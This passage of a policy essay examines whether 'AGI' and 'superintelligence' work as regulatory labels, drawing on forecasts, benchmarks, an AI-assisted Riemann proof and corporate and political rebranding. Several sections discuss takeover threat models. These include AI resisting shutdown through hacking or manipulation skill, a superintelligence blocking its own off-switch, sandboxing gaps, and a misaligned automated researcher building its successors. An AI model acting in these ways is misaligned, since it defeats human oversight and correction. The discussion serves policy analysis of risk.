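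Separate terms might also prevent misunderstanding. When OpenAI's president says that AGI is here, some listeners think he means the dangerous machine of science fiction. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI, or else something that is conscious or has a soul. The term is also ambiguous in academic writing. *Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI* (2025) warns that regulation might become extraordinarily hard if AGI means a superintelligence "far beyond human comprehension". It then favors defining AGI as AI that can improve or copy itself, and reports that experts also disagree about whether to count chatbots that look up documents before they answer. These definitions cover such different systems that a regulator relying on the paper might not know which to prepare for.

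Separate labels for AGI and superintelligence (ASI) would help a regulator if her advisers used them in the same way. But once people learn that ASI is the dangerous kind, they could take "it's only AGI" as reassurance, which nobody has shown to be justified.

Separate labels also make clear that progress need not stop at AGI. A government that thinks of AGI as the finish line could conclude, when a company reaches it, that the largest changes are over. Genewein and colleagues give reasons to expect more. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on AI hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. These multiply to roughly 11, so "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, it would grow by a factor of ten billion.

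They do not claim that ability would grow at the same rate, because each improvement may need much more computation than the last. They also doubt that the arrival of AGI would bring one great change, and think a series of changes may be more likely. In a later essay, *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) describes the period beyond AGI as a matter for empirical research and governance rather than philosophical speculation. These points strongly support having some term for much more capable systems, but they give no reason to keep "AGI" as well, so Toner can accept all of them.

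Finally, the terms are already in use, so officials would not have to learn new ones. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, describes three successive levels of AI: narrow AI, AGI and ASI. But it reports that most experts classify ChatGPT as narrow AI, though some think current models are more advanced than that. Altman classifies them as AGI. Adopting these familiar terms would not settle the disagreement over which level current models have reached.

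### Three policy problems and their labels

A government that adopted one of these versions could sort its problems by label, but doing so would be worthwhile only if the label affected what the government did.

| Problem | If AGI is already here | If AGI is still ahead | If "AGI" is dropped | What the government needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses now | AGI | Neither label | No label | Which work AI is replacing, and at what cost |
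| Cyberattack by current models | AGI | Neither label | No label | What the models can break into, and who can use them |
| Loss of human control | Superintelligence, or AGI if it comes early | Superintelligence, AGI or neither | Superintelligence, or no label | Whether people can still monitor, correct and stop the system |

AI companies already discuss job losses under different labels. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its economic proposals as preparation for superintelligence. According to The Decoder, they include a public wealth fund, a four-day working week and higher capital gains taxes for top earners. The DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind's outlet for essays about AGI, evaluates eleven policies for economic disruption in *Economic policy for AGI*. A finance minister could compare the two lists by what each policy costs and whom it helps. Whether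 a company expects the disruption to come from AGI or superintelligence would add nothing to that comparison.

The price of AI may matter more to policymakers than the label "AGI" or "ASI". Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if the best models stopped improving, employers could afford to use today's AI in far more jobs. Genewein and colleagues call this prospect "cognitive industrialization", by analogy with what machines did to manual work.

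A word for stronger systems is of some use in employment policy because it reminds officials to look further ahead. Retraining a translator as a bookkeeper makes sense if AI is about to stall, but not if it will soon do bookkeeping too. But the official who runs the scheme needs a forecast of whether AI will do bookkeeping, which the word "superintelligence" does not provide. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reaches a similar conclusion about schools. He doubts that Astra is AGI, but thinks AI could make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete before it meets every philosopher's definition of AGI.

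The proposal could do some harm where cyberattacks are concerned. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), an October interview, Altman discusses how AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Genewein and colleagues cite another case, in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The same skill can help a software company fix its product or a criminal break into it.

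Under Altman's scheme, this problem arises at AGI, the stage that he says "didn't change the world that much", and under Google DeepMind's it arises before AGI. It isn't a problem of superintelligence under either scheme, since Genewein and colleagues exclude systems that are superhuman in only a few areas. Yet governments urgently need to decide whether to test models for this skill before release, who may use the strongest ones, and how quickly companies must repair the flaws. If officials kept their strictest measures for superintelligence, those measures wouldn't apply to the systems that pose this problem.

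The ASI label seems to have been created to address loss of human control. If people cannot understand what a system is doing or compete with it, ordinary supervision will not be enough, and a government might reasonably forbid anyone to build it.

Even so, control could fail earlier. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, explains that an "uncontrollable AI" need not be AGI or superintelligence. Great skill at either hacking or manipulating people might make a system practically impossible to shut down. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to reserve attention for superintelligence, describe a takeover that begins with AIs only slightly smarter than people. They call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction. And a machine that people could still control might start I. J. Good's intelligence explosion.

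The two-label proposal also has a timing problem. Suppose a government orders developers to install a reliable way to shut a system down once it is superintelligent. By then the system may be able to prevent this, so the developers would have to install and test the shutdown mechanism on its weaker predecessors, which the proposal calls AGI. The label "superintelligence" may help officials identify what they are preparing for, but most of the work has to happen while systems are still labeled AGI. In the interview about PHP, Altman describes an unsolved problem with sandboxing, which means running a model in an isolated environment so that it cannot reach other computers.

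*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) instead separates commercial AI from "state-grade" AI, based on how governments and companies handle a system. It also marks the points at which a commercial project moves into a classified programme or open research comes under export controls. Officials can use this split to identify which rules and agencies are involved. But entering a classified programme does not change a model's abilities, so they cannot use the split to judge whether the move was wise.

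### What it costs to say that AGI has arrived

Under Altman's version, everyone would accept that AGI is here before anyone has shown it. One objection is that this rewards the companies that make the claim. After the release of Astra, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's Jensen Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both had something to gain, since Brockman was launching a product and Huang, as 吴 notes, used the occasion to stress the computing power Nvidia had supplied.

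The claim also carried little risk for OpenAI. When a reporter asked Brockman whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term, and sees no downside for the company in doing so.

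Defenders of the concession can answer that it makes the label worthless, because OpenAI gains nothing by calling its own model AGI if every leading model is AGI. Forrester applies the label to Astra and also to Anthropic's Claude Fable when Fable runs in the right software, and Agüera y Arcas would apply it to language models that are now years out of date. This answer is fair for "AGI", but the companies can start competing to claim superintelligence instead, and OpenAI's April paper already described the transition to superintelligence as under way.

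A more serious worry is that conceding that AGI has arrived makes present risks look settled. If a forecaster announces that a hurricane has arrived when only its first band of rain has, the people who got wet will conclude that hurricanes are survivable and that their town's preparations were excessive. Researchers warned for years that AGI could be dangerous. If everyone now agrees that it has already arrived, those warnings will seem to have been wrong, although many of them concerned much stronger systems than those now called AGI.

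OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes an earlier milestone in the same way, recalling that the Turing test "went whooshing by" and that daily life "just kept going". But a lack of immediate disruption after a milestone is weak evidence that it was harmless. A machine that can pass for a person can also deceive one, and criminals may take some time to make full use of that.

Some people who concede that AGI has arrived remain concerned about it. David Danks, one of the four academics who argued in Nature that current models qualify, told Erika Johnson that systems able to affect the world without going through a human raise "a host of challenging ethical, societal and psychological questions". Forrester tells companies to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard and change what their next planning meeting is about. Altman, by contrast, conceded AGI to move on to the next topic.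 The same concession can support more urgency or less, so whoever makes it should say which they intend. OpenAI's own turn to superintelligence has not reassured everyone. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that critics called the company's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

The last drawback is that AGI would no longer serve as a warning sign, and some promises depend on recognizing when it is near. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. If AGI had already arrived in 2025, the time to keep that promise had passed without anyone noticing.

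One reply is that the arrival of AGI was never going to be a clear warning. 吴 reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to identify the turning point, even afterwards. A warning is of little use if people cannot agree whether it has come. But this is a reason to repair the promises tied to AGI before giving up the word. A company that has promised to stop competing "close to AGI" could replace that phrase with something outsiders can check, such as the first model that does most of the company's own research. Declaring AGI past without making that change would cancel the promise.

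## Whether a line between AGI and superintelligence can be drawn

If AGI has already been reached, only the term "superintelligence" can still be used to warn of what is coming. It is the better term in one respect, because many of its definitions specify the best humans as the comparison, while most definitions of AGI leave open whether the machine must match an average adult or an expert. Definitions of superintelligence still differ on what counts as surpassing the best humans.

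### What definitions of superintelligence require

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who forecast AI progress for the nonprofit AI Futures Project, use a newer standard. One milestone they try to date is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, but not necessarily by a large margin.

| Whose standard | Whom the AI must surpass | In which fields | By how much |
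|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans in general | Nearly every domain that matters | "Greatly" |
| Toner | Humans | Most or all | "Far" |
| Altman, 2025 | Any person, even with AI's help | Three very senior jobs | Any lead |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | The smartest humans, even with AI's help | Not stated | Any lead |
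| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years | More than a few areas | In about a tenth of the time |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Any person or real group | Every domain of practical importance | Enough that nobody can compete |
| Lifland and colleagues (top-expert milestone) | Top human experts | Virtually all tasks | Any lead |

An AI could surpass every individual and still do worse than an organisation. No engineer could design a modern airliner alone, so an AI might know more about wings, engines and flight software than any engineer and still design a worse airliner than Airbus. If the worry is loss of control, organisations are the right comparison, because people would use armies, police forces and security companies against a rogue AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, and Genewein and colleagues, set their standards at the level of organisations. Altman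 and OpenAI compare the AI with a person assisted by AI, so better models also make that person harder to surpass.

"Far" and "much" cause less trouble where someone can measure the margin. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player whose rating is d points above an opponent's should on average win this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player with a 400-point Elo lead over an opponent has an expected score of about 91%. A law about chess could define "far better" as a 400-point lead, and the threshold would be clear. Social skills and general wisdom, both of which Bostrom included in his 1998 definition of superintelligence, have no such scale.

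Even where the margin between a machine and the best humans can be measured, it may reflect human limits more than the machine's ability. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that plays far better than Carlsen is not especially hard, because evolution prepared people to walk over rough ground and recognise what they see, but not to play chess. A machine with modest abilities can therefore be far ahead of the best humans at chess or arithmetic, while the same margin at an everyday task might require an extraordinary machine.

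Every definition of superintelligence except Good's raises the same dispute as AGI over which fields count. "Nearly every domain that matters" requires someone to decide which domains matter, and a nurse and a hedge fund manager may well disagree. Good's definition avoids this disagreement over values because it requires the machine to surpass everyone at everything, but it is also the most demanding definition, so a machine would meet it last.

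Most of the definitions are also written for a single machine. Bostrom excluded companies in his 1998 paper because they are not intellects, but in his 2014 book he allowed for a "collective superintelligence" made up of many smaller minds. Developers can run as many copies of a model as their chips allow. If a developer ran 50,000 copies, each about as good as a competent engineer, no single copy would surpass the best human at anything, but together, with no need for sleep, they might outdo any engineering firm. If a law covered only "a superintelligent system", the developer could truthfully say that no single copy was superintelligent.

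Goldfeder and colleagues expect a different kind of division, into specialised systems. They argue that specialised AI should beat general AI because a system with limited resources does better at a task by concentrating on it. Instead of AGI, they want researchers to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people cannot. On this view, the world could get a superhuman chemist and a superhuman programmer as separate products, and never a single superintelligence. Recent results in mathematics do not support this prediction, since they came largely from general language models. But a definition applied to one model at a time could miss either arrangement.

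### The record in mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he discovered the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below any given point can differ from the usual estimate, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

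The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost fourteen years to read at fifty pages a day. Nobody has to read it to know that it is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how they certified the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is short. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the proof.

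Other results needed less human help. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. If "superhuman" means solving problems that the best people had tried and failed to solve, AI is now superhuman in at least some parts of mathematics.

It is less clear that this record meets OpenAI's own definition of superintelligence, even within mathematics. That definition requires AI to outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI help, and the most famous result came from a human with AI help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion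 late in the argument. A model falls short of the definition as long as an expert working with it can prove what it would not have proved alone. The single-prompt results are better evidence that AI meets the definition, because a human expert had little left to add.

The standard set by Genewein and colleagues looks surprisingly close to being met in this one subject. Mathematicians had tried for far more than ten years to prove the Riemann hypothesis without success, and Alpöge and Claude needed months. The comparison is loose, because those mathematicians were never a coordinated team of tens of thousands, and Alpöge and Claude could build on what they had learned. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

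The case that current AI is superintelligent is weak outside mathematics. Genewein and colleagues' definition excludes systems that are superhuman in only a few areas. Bostrom's requires superhuman performance in practically every field, and Yudkowsky and Soares's requires an AI that no team of people could compete with. The best AI agent meets neither of these requirements, since it still falls short of a professional on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Nobody has shown that an AI would run a country or a large company better than a person who consults an AI. Lifland and colleagues place even their top-expert milestone in the future.

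### Questions about coffee mugs

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test that most people would find easy, shows another part of what is missing. It tests 18 models on 544 simple questions. One task is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so that a model cannot get full credit for one lucky answer.

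On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average was 85.8%. A small error rate can produce such a drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time has only about an 86% chance of getting five answers in a row right if its mistakes are independent. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

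These scores understate how well the models do on simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they wanted failures that would look absurd. People would also make mistakes if they counted mugs for hours. Still, the exam is enough to show that the models don't meet Good's definition, which covers *all* intellectual activities. It is weaker evidence that they don't meet Bostrom's, which refers to fields, because counting mugs is hardly a field.

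Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling, which is what it can get right at least once in several tries, from its floor, which is what it gets right every time. This helps to explain how the same technology can prove the Riemann hypothesis and miscount mugs. In mathematics, a high ceiling is enough because failed attempts can be discarded. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of proving a theorem on each independent try, thirty tries give it a 96% chance of at least one proof (1 − 0.9³⁰), and the proof checker Lean will reject the failures. Diplomacy requires a high floor, because a president can't send an enemy thirty versions of a peace proposal and keep the one that worked.

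Superintelligence differs from superhuman ability in mathematics in more than the number of subjects it covers. A machine can check a mathematical proof, but it can't check much of what a superintelligence would have to do well, such as governing or judging which research is worth doing. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This tested an ability that a list of proved theorems can't measure. The test dates from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, and newer models may do better.

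### Distance in meaning and distance in time

Toner recommends "superintelligence" only as a pointer to something still far off. In a footnote to her essay, she explains that she means far away "in concept-space", and adds, "who knows how far away it is in time". Her premise therefore concerns whether today's systems already meet some people's definitions of superintelligence and fail others', as they do with AGI.

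By that test she is right for now, because no definition in the table clearly fits any existing system. Her own rough wording, "far smarter than humans in most or all ways", is the most open to dispute. Someone could argue that Astra qualifies by taking "humans" to mean ordinary adults and "most" to mean a little over half. Bostrom's 2014 definition also compares the machine with humans in general, but "nearly every domain" is harder to satisfy than "most ways".

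"AGI" was useful in Toner's sense for about twenty years, from the search for a book title around 2002 to the release of ChatGPT. If Lifland and colleagues are right, "superintelligence" will be useful for a much shorter time.

In November 2026 all the forecasters expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. One of their methods, a simple model by Tom Davidson, puts superintelligence about a year away if AI can set off explosive progress through better software alone, without more chips.

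The most important evidence used by Lifland and colleagues came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Their simpler extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and one version of their main model gives a median of February 2027. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, partly because it could help competitors go faster, so outsiders have trouble checking the figure that the forecast mostly depends on.

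The same group's forecasts moved a good deal during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought one forecaster's median date for the automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Yet even under the most aggressive of the August models, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Since one report moved the median date by more than a year, a later report could move it back.

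Recent experience still gives little reason to assume that the dates are too early. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters (the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated AI the most, but that AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

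Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly. They disagree with the AI Futures Project largely about what happens next, because they expect slow-moving institutions to hold back AI's effects. Their example is new medicines, which AI may well discover faster but which will still need years of clinical trials. This view follows from an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

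Both groups could be right about most of this. A laboratory might build a system that surpasses every expert in 2027, and hospitals and courts might look much the same in 2030. The groups mainly disagree about whether AI can soon do open-ended research, because the forecast by Lifland and colleagues depends on AI replacing the people who decide which experiments to run. The title of METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, refers to research as a whole, but its estimate of a doubling concerns well-specified tasks. Kapoor and colleagues would expect AI to improve fastest on those tasks. The rejected papers support their view, and the measured acceleration supports the AI Futures Project, but neither settles what models will do in 2027.

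### Whether a law could act in time

The two-label proposal works only if there is time between AGI and superintelligence for governments to act. How much time depends on what counts as AGI. If the first large language models were AGI, as Agüera y Arcas believes, that period has already lasted years. If AGI has to match the best human at every cognitive task, it may arrive only shortly before superintelligence.

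An estimate of the time to superintelligence is more useful if it starts from a more definite milestone, such as the full automation of coding. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, coding becomes fully automated and superintelligence follows within a single year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened in 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the same steps would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delay, before counting any help from AI itself. By July, new data had raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75% of the prediction.

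Legislatures rarely move that fast. New York's RAISE Act takes effect just over a year after the governor's signature. If lawmakers waited until AI had taken over a company's research, then passed a law with the same delay, superintelligence might arrive before the law took effect. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI comes within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend, which they treat as a reason to hurry. They also think annual assessments would be too slow, and want governments to reconsider their plans in response to observable events, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

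Lawmakers could avoid the delay by passing the law now, but someone would still have to apply it. A ban on building superintelligence has to work before the system exists, so an official would have to judge what the finished model will be able to do from an unfinished version or a weaker predecessor. The existing definitions are of little help with this. The comparison that Genewein and colleagues describe would require 20,000 experts working for ten years, which would cost $40 billion at $200,000 a year each. The result would probably come too late to stop the system from being built.

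The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, which would lengthen the interval. But the decision to pause would have to come while existing systems are still well short of superintelligence.

### Day, night and headlights

Defenders of the two labels can reply that a rough boundary is good enough. Noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night, and people plan their lives around the difference even though nobody can name the second when one becomes the other. Similarly, a spam filter is plainly not superintelligent, and a machine that could outdo every company and government plainly would be.

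This reply is correct for ordinary conversation, and it sometimes works for law. Many American states require drivers to turn on their headlights half an hour after sunset. The cutoff is arbitrary, but it works because daylight fades along a single scale, anyone can look up the time of sunset in advance, and a driver who is five minutes late rarely causes harm. If the legislature has chosen a bad cutoff, it can change the rule later.

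AI capability can't be measured on a single scale. AI is close to superintelligent in parts of mathematics but still below human level at handling objects such as coffee mugs. There is also no reliable forecast of when AI will reach a given level, as the AI Futures Project's revisions to its forecasts over a year show. And if a superintelligence escaped human control, the legislature might not get another chance to decide where the line should be.

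Clear cases would not help a court much, because nobody will prosecute the maker of a spam filter for building superintelligence. If AI improves incrementally, the first system that anyone wants to treat as superintelligent will be a borderline case, and its developer will have a great deal of money to spend on arguing that it is not superintelligent.

The reply still works when lawmakers can draw the line well on the safe side. Drivers lose almost nothing by turning their headlights on early. Stopping AI development well short of superintelligence could mean giving up a great deal, including medicines that people need. A government that thought the danger serious enough could still accept that loss without deciding exactly where superintelligence begins. Its line would then fall among systems that the two-label proposal calls AGI, and the law would need some other way to describe them.

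The argument that a rough boundary is good enough is also stronger for liability than for licensing. A court deciding who should pay for damage can examine what a particular system did, much as courts already decide whether someone took reasonable care, while an official deciding whether to license a training run has no such record. This advantage depends on the damage leaving a working court and someone who can pay.

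### Dangers that come before either label

Some abilities may become dangerous while people are still arguing about AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI need not be general to be powerful, since humans are specialised and have still achieved a great deal. They mean this as advice for people building useful systems, but it applies equally to harmful ones.

The difference between ceiling and floor is one reason to expect this order. A hospital that wants to replace a staff member needs a system that is right nearly every time. A criminal breaking into a company's network needs to succeed only once, usually learns at once whether an attempt worked, and can easily try again. A model that succeeds one time in ten is therefore very useful to the criminal but useless to the hospital. Definitions of AGI and superintelligence mostly describe what a system can do across many fields, and anyone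 who reads them as requiring dependable work will apply the labels only after models have become useful to criminals.

Automated AI research could also come first. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher before AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything, and they call for a pause because of the earlier system. They think companies are not on track to make such a researcher reliably share human aims, and that using one that doesn't share them to build its own successors would leave people in "an extremely bad position". They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. Because this system would only have to excel at one kind of work, it might not meet Hassabis's definition of AGI or any definition of superintelligence in the table. A law that applied only to superintelligence would then not prevent its use in designing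 the first superintelligent system.

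## How companies, politicians and campaigners use the two words

Since the start of 2025, many companies, politicians and campaigners have switched from "AGI" to "superintelligence". Forecasters choose a definition so that others can later check their predictions, but these groups are trying to persuade different audiences. As a result, "superintelligence" has gained new meanings, including one that covers every existing AI system.

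### Companies rename their goal

At a press conference on January 21, 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres for AI. Masayoshi Son, who heads SoftBank, one of the main investors, said there that AGI was coming "very, very soon" but was not the goal: "After that, artificial superintelligence." *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with his words and attacks the whole idea of AGI. Having two successive goals helps anyone raising money, because the first looks close enough to justify investing now and the second gives investors a reason to keep investing after the company reaches the first.

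Sam Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". He said that companies and individuals define it differently, and that a definition based on how much of the world's work AI does will shift as work changes. Both are good reasons, but they were also convenient for OpenAI, which was then in dispute with Microsoft over the AGI clause. Thirteen months later, after that dispute was settled, Brockman used the same term to publicize the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

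Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, once said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, as Hanna and Bender recall. In June 2025 he gathered Meta's AI teams into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later, in his open letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised everyone their own superintelligence that would know them well, help them with their goals and perhaps use a pair of glasses to see what they see. Others in the industry, he wrote, want instead to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work.

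That vision suits a company that sells glasses and runs social networks for billions of people. It is harder to reconcile with older definitions, such as that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who reserve "superintelligence" for a machine that no group of people could compete with. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has used the word in something like their sense. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes him as finding it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

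Microsoft dealt with this difficulty by adding the adjective "humanist". In November 2025, nine days after a new contract with OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself, the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He describes very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, stays within limits and tends to specialise in one domain, such as medical diagnosis. But a system that diagnosed illness better than any doctor and did nothing else would be narrow AI, like Deep Blue. Building such systems may well be safer than building superintelligence, in which case Microsoft is using the word partly for an alternative to what it usually means.

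Anthropic uses a bland term, "powerful AI", for a formidable system. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei rejected "AGI" as imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction and hype. The powerful AI he describes would be smarter than Nobel Prize winners, use a computer as a remote worker does, spend weeks on a task without help and run in millions of copies. Few definitions of AGI require so much, and those copies together would come close to what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House to expect systems of roughly this kind by late 2026 or early 2027. An official could check much of Amodei's description item by item, but someone who heard only "powerful AI" might reasonably think it meant a good chatbot.

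### A petition against superintelligence

Campaigners have changed their vocabulary too. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Naming a model made the threshold fairly definite, but it dated quickly. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were already using products that exceeded it.

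The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025, avoids this. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Its preamble acknowledges that AI tools may bring great benefits and describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

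The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 other people later signed. This group probably could not agree on what to do about today's chatbots, and signing the statement did not require them to. Their agreement on the statement is probably the best practical case for a separate word for systems that do not exist yet. A petition against AGI would have raised the dispute over whether AGI was already here.

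The statement does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus, how anyone would measure public buy-in, or what margin counts as "significantly". Legislation such as the Sanders–Casar bill has to settle these questions, which a petition can leave open.

The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, which an advocacy group commissioned. A combined 64% thought either that nobody should develop "superhuman" AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. "Superhuman" more or less explains itself, so the answers are evidence of what people want but not of what they understand by "superintelligence".

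### President Trump's "Super Intelligence"

Exactly eleven months after the statement appeared, President Trump gave the campaigners' word to all AI.

Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the rebranding back to July 2025, when Trump said he could not stand the word "artificial" and called the technology "pure genius". That December he tried out "supreme intelligence". On September 19, 2026, he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme". Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that all United States documents would switch to "super intelligence", which had not been one of the options. He said the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake, and it is not fake", as quoted by Kovac (2026) in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels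 with climate change in UN address*.

In the same speech Trump rejected international supervision of AI as a "globalist scheme". RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that the leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Trump used "superintelligence" to argue that the technology is too valuable to restrain, while campaigners use the word to argue that it needs restraint.

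On September 29 he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", and not to acknowledge the old terms. As Giella explains, the order gives Super Intelligence the definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

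This definition is not bad by the usual standards of legal drafting, since an official can apply it without deciding who the smartest human is. But it also covers spam filters and Deep Blue. Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was taking over an existing technical term. Toner had recommended that term because it still referred to something far beyond current systems, which it no longer does under the order.

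Suppose an intelligence analyst wants to warn the president that China may soon build a machine no army or company could compete with. If she reports that China is close to Super Intelligence, she is wrong, because China has had it for decades by the order's definition. She has to use another term or describe the machine, and her readers have to remember which meaning earlier reports used.

The industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the White House writes "Super Intelligence" as two, with capitals. Careful writers can use the spelling to keep the two meanings apart, but the terms sound the same when spoken. Giella mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, and that the White House has launched a competition for children to explore Super Intelligence. Someone who heard both items on the radio could think they were about the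 same thing.

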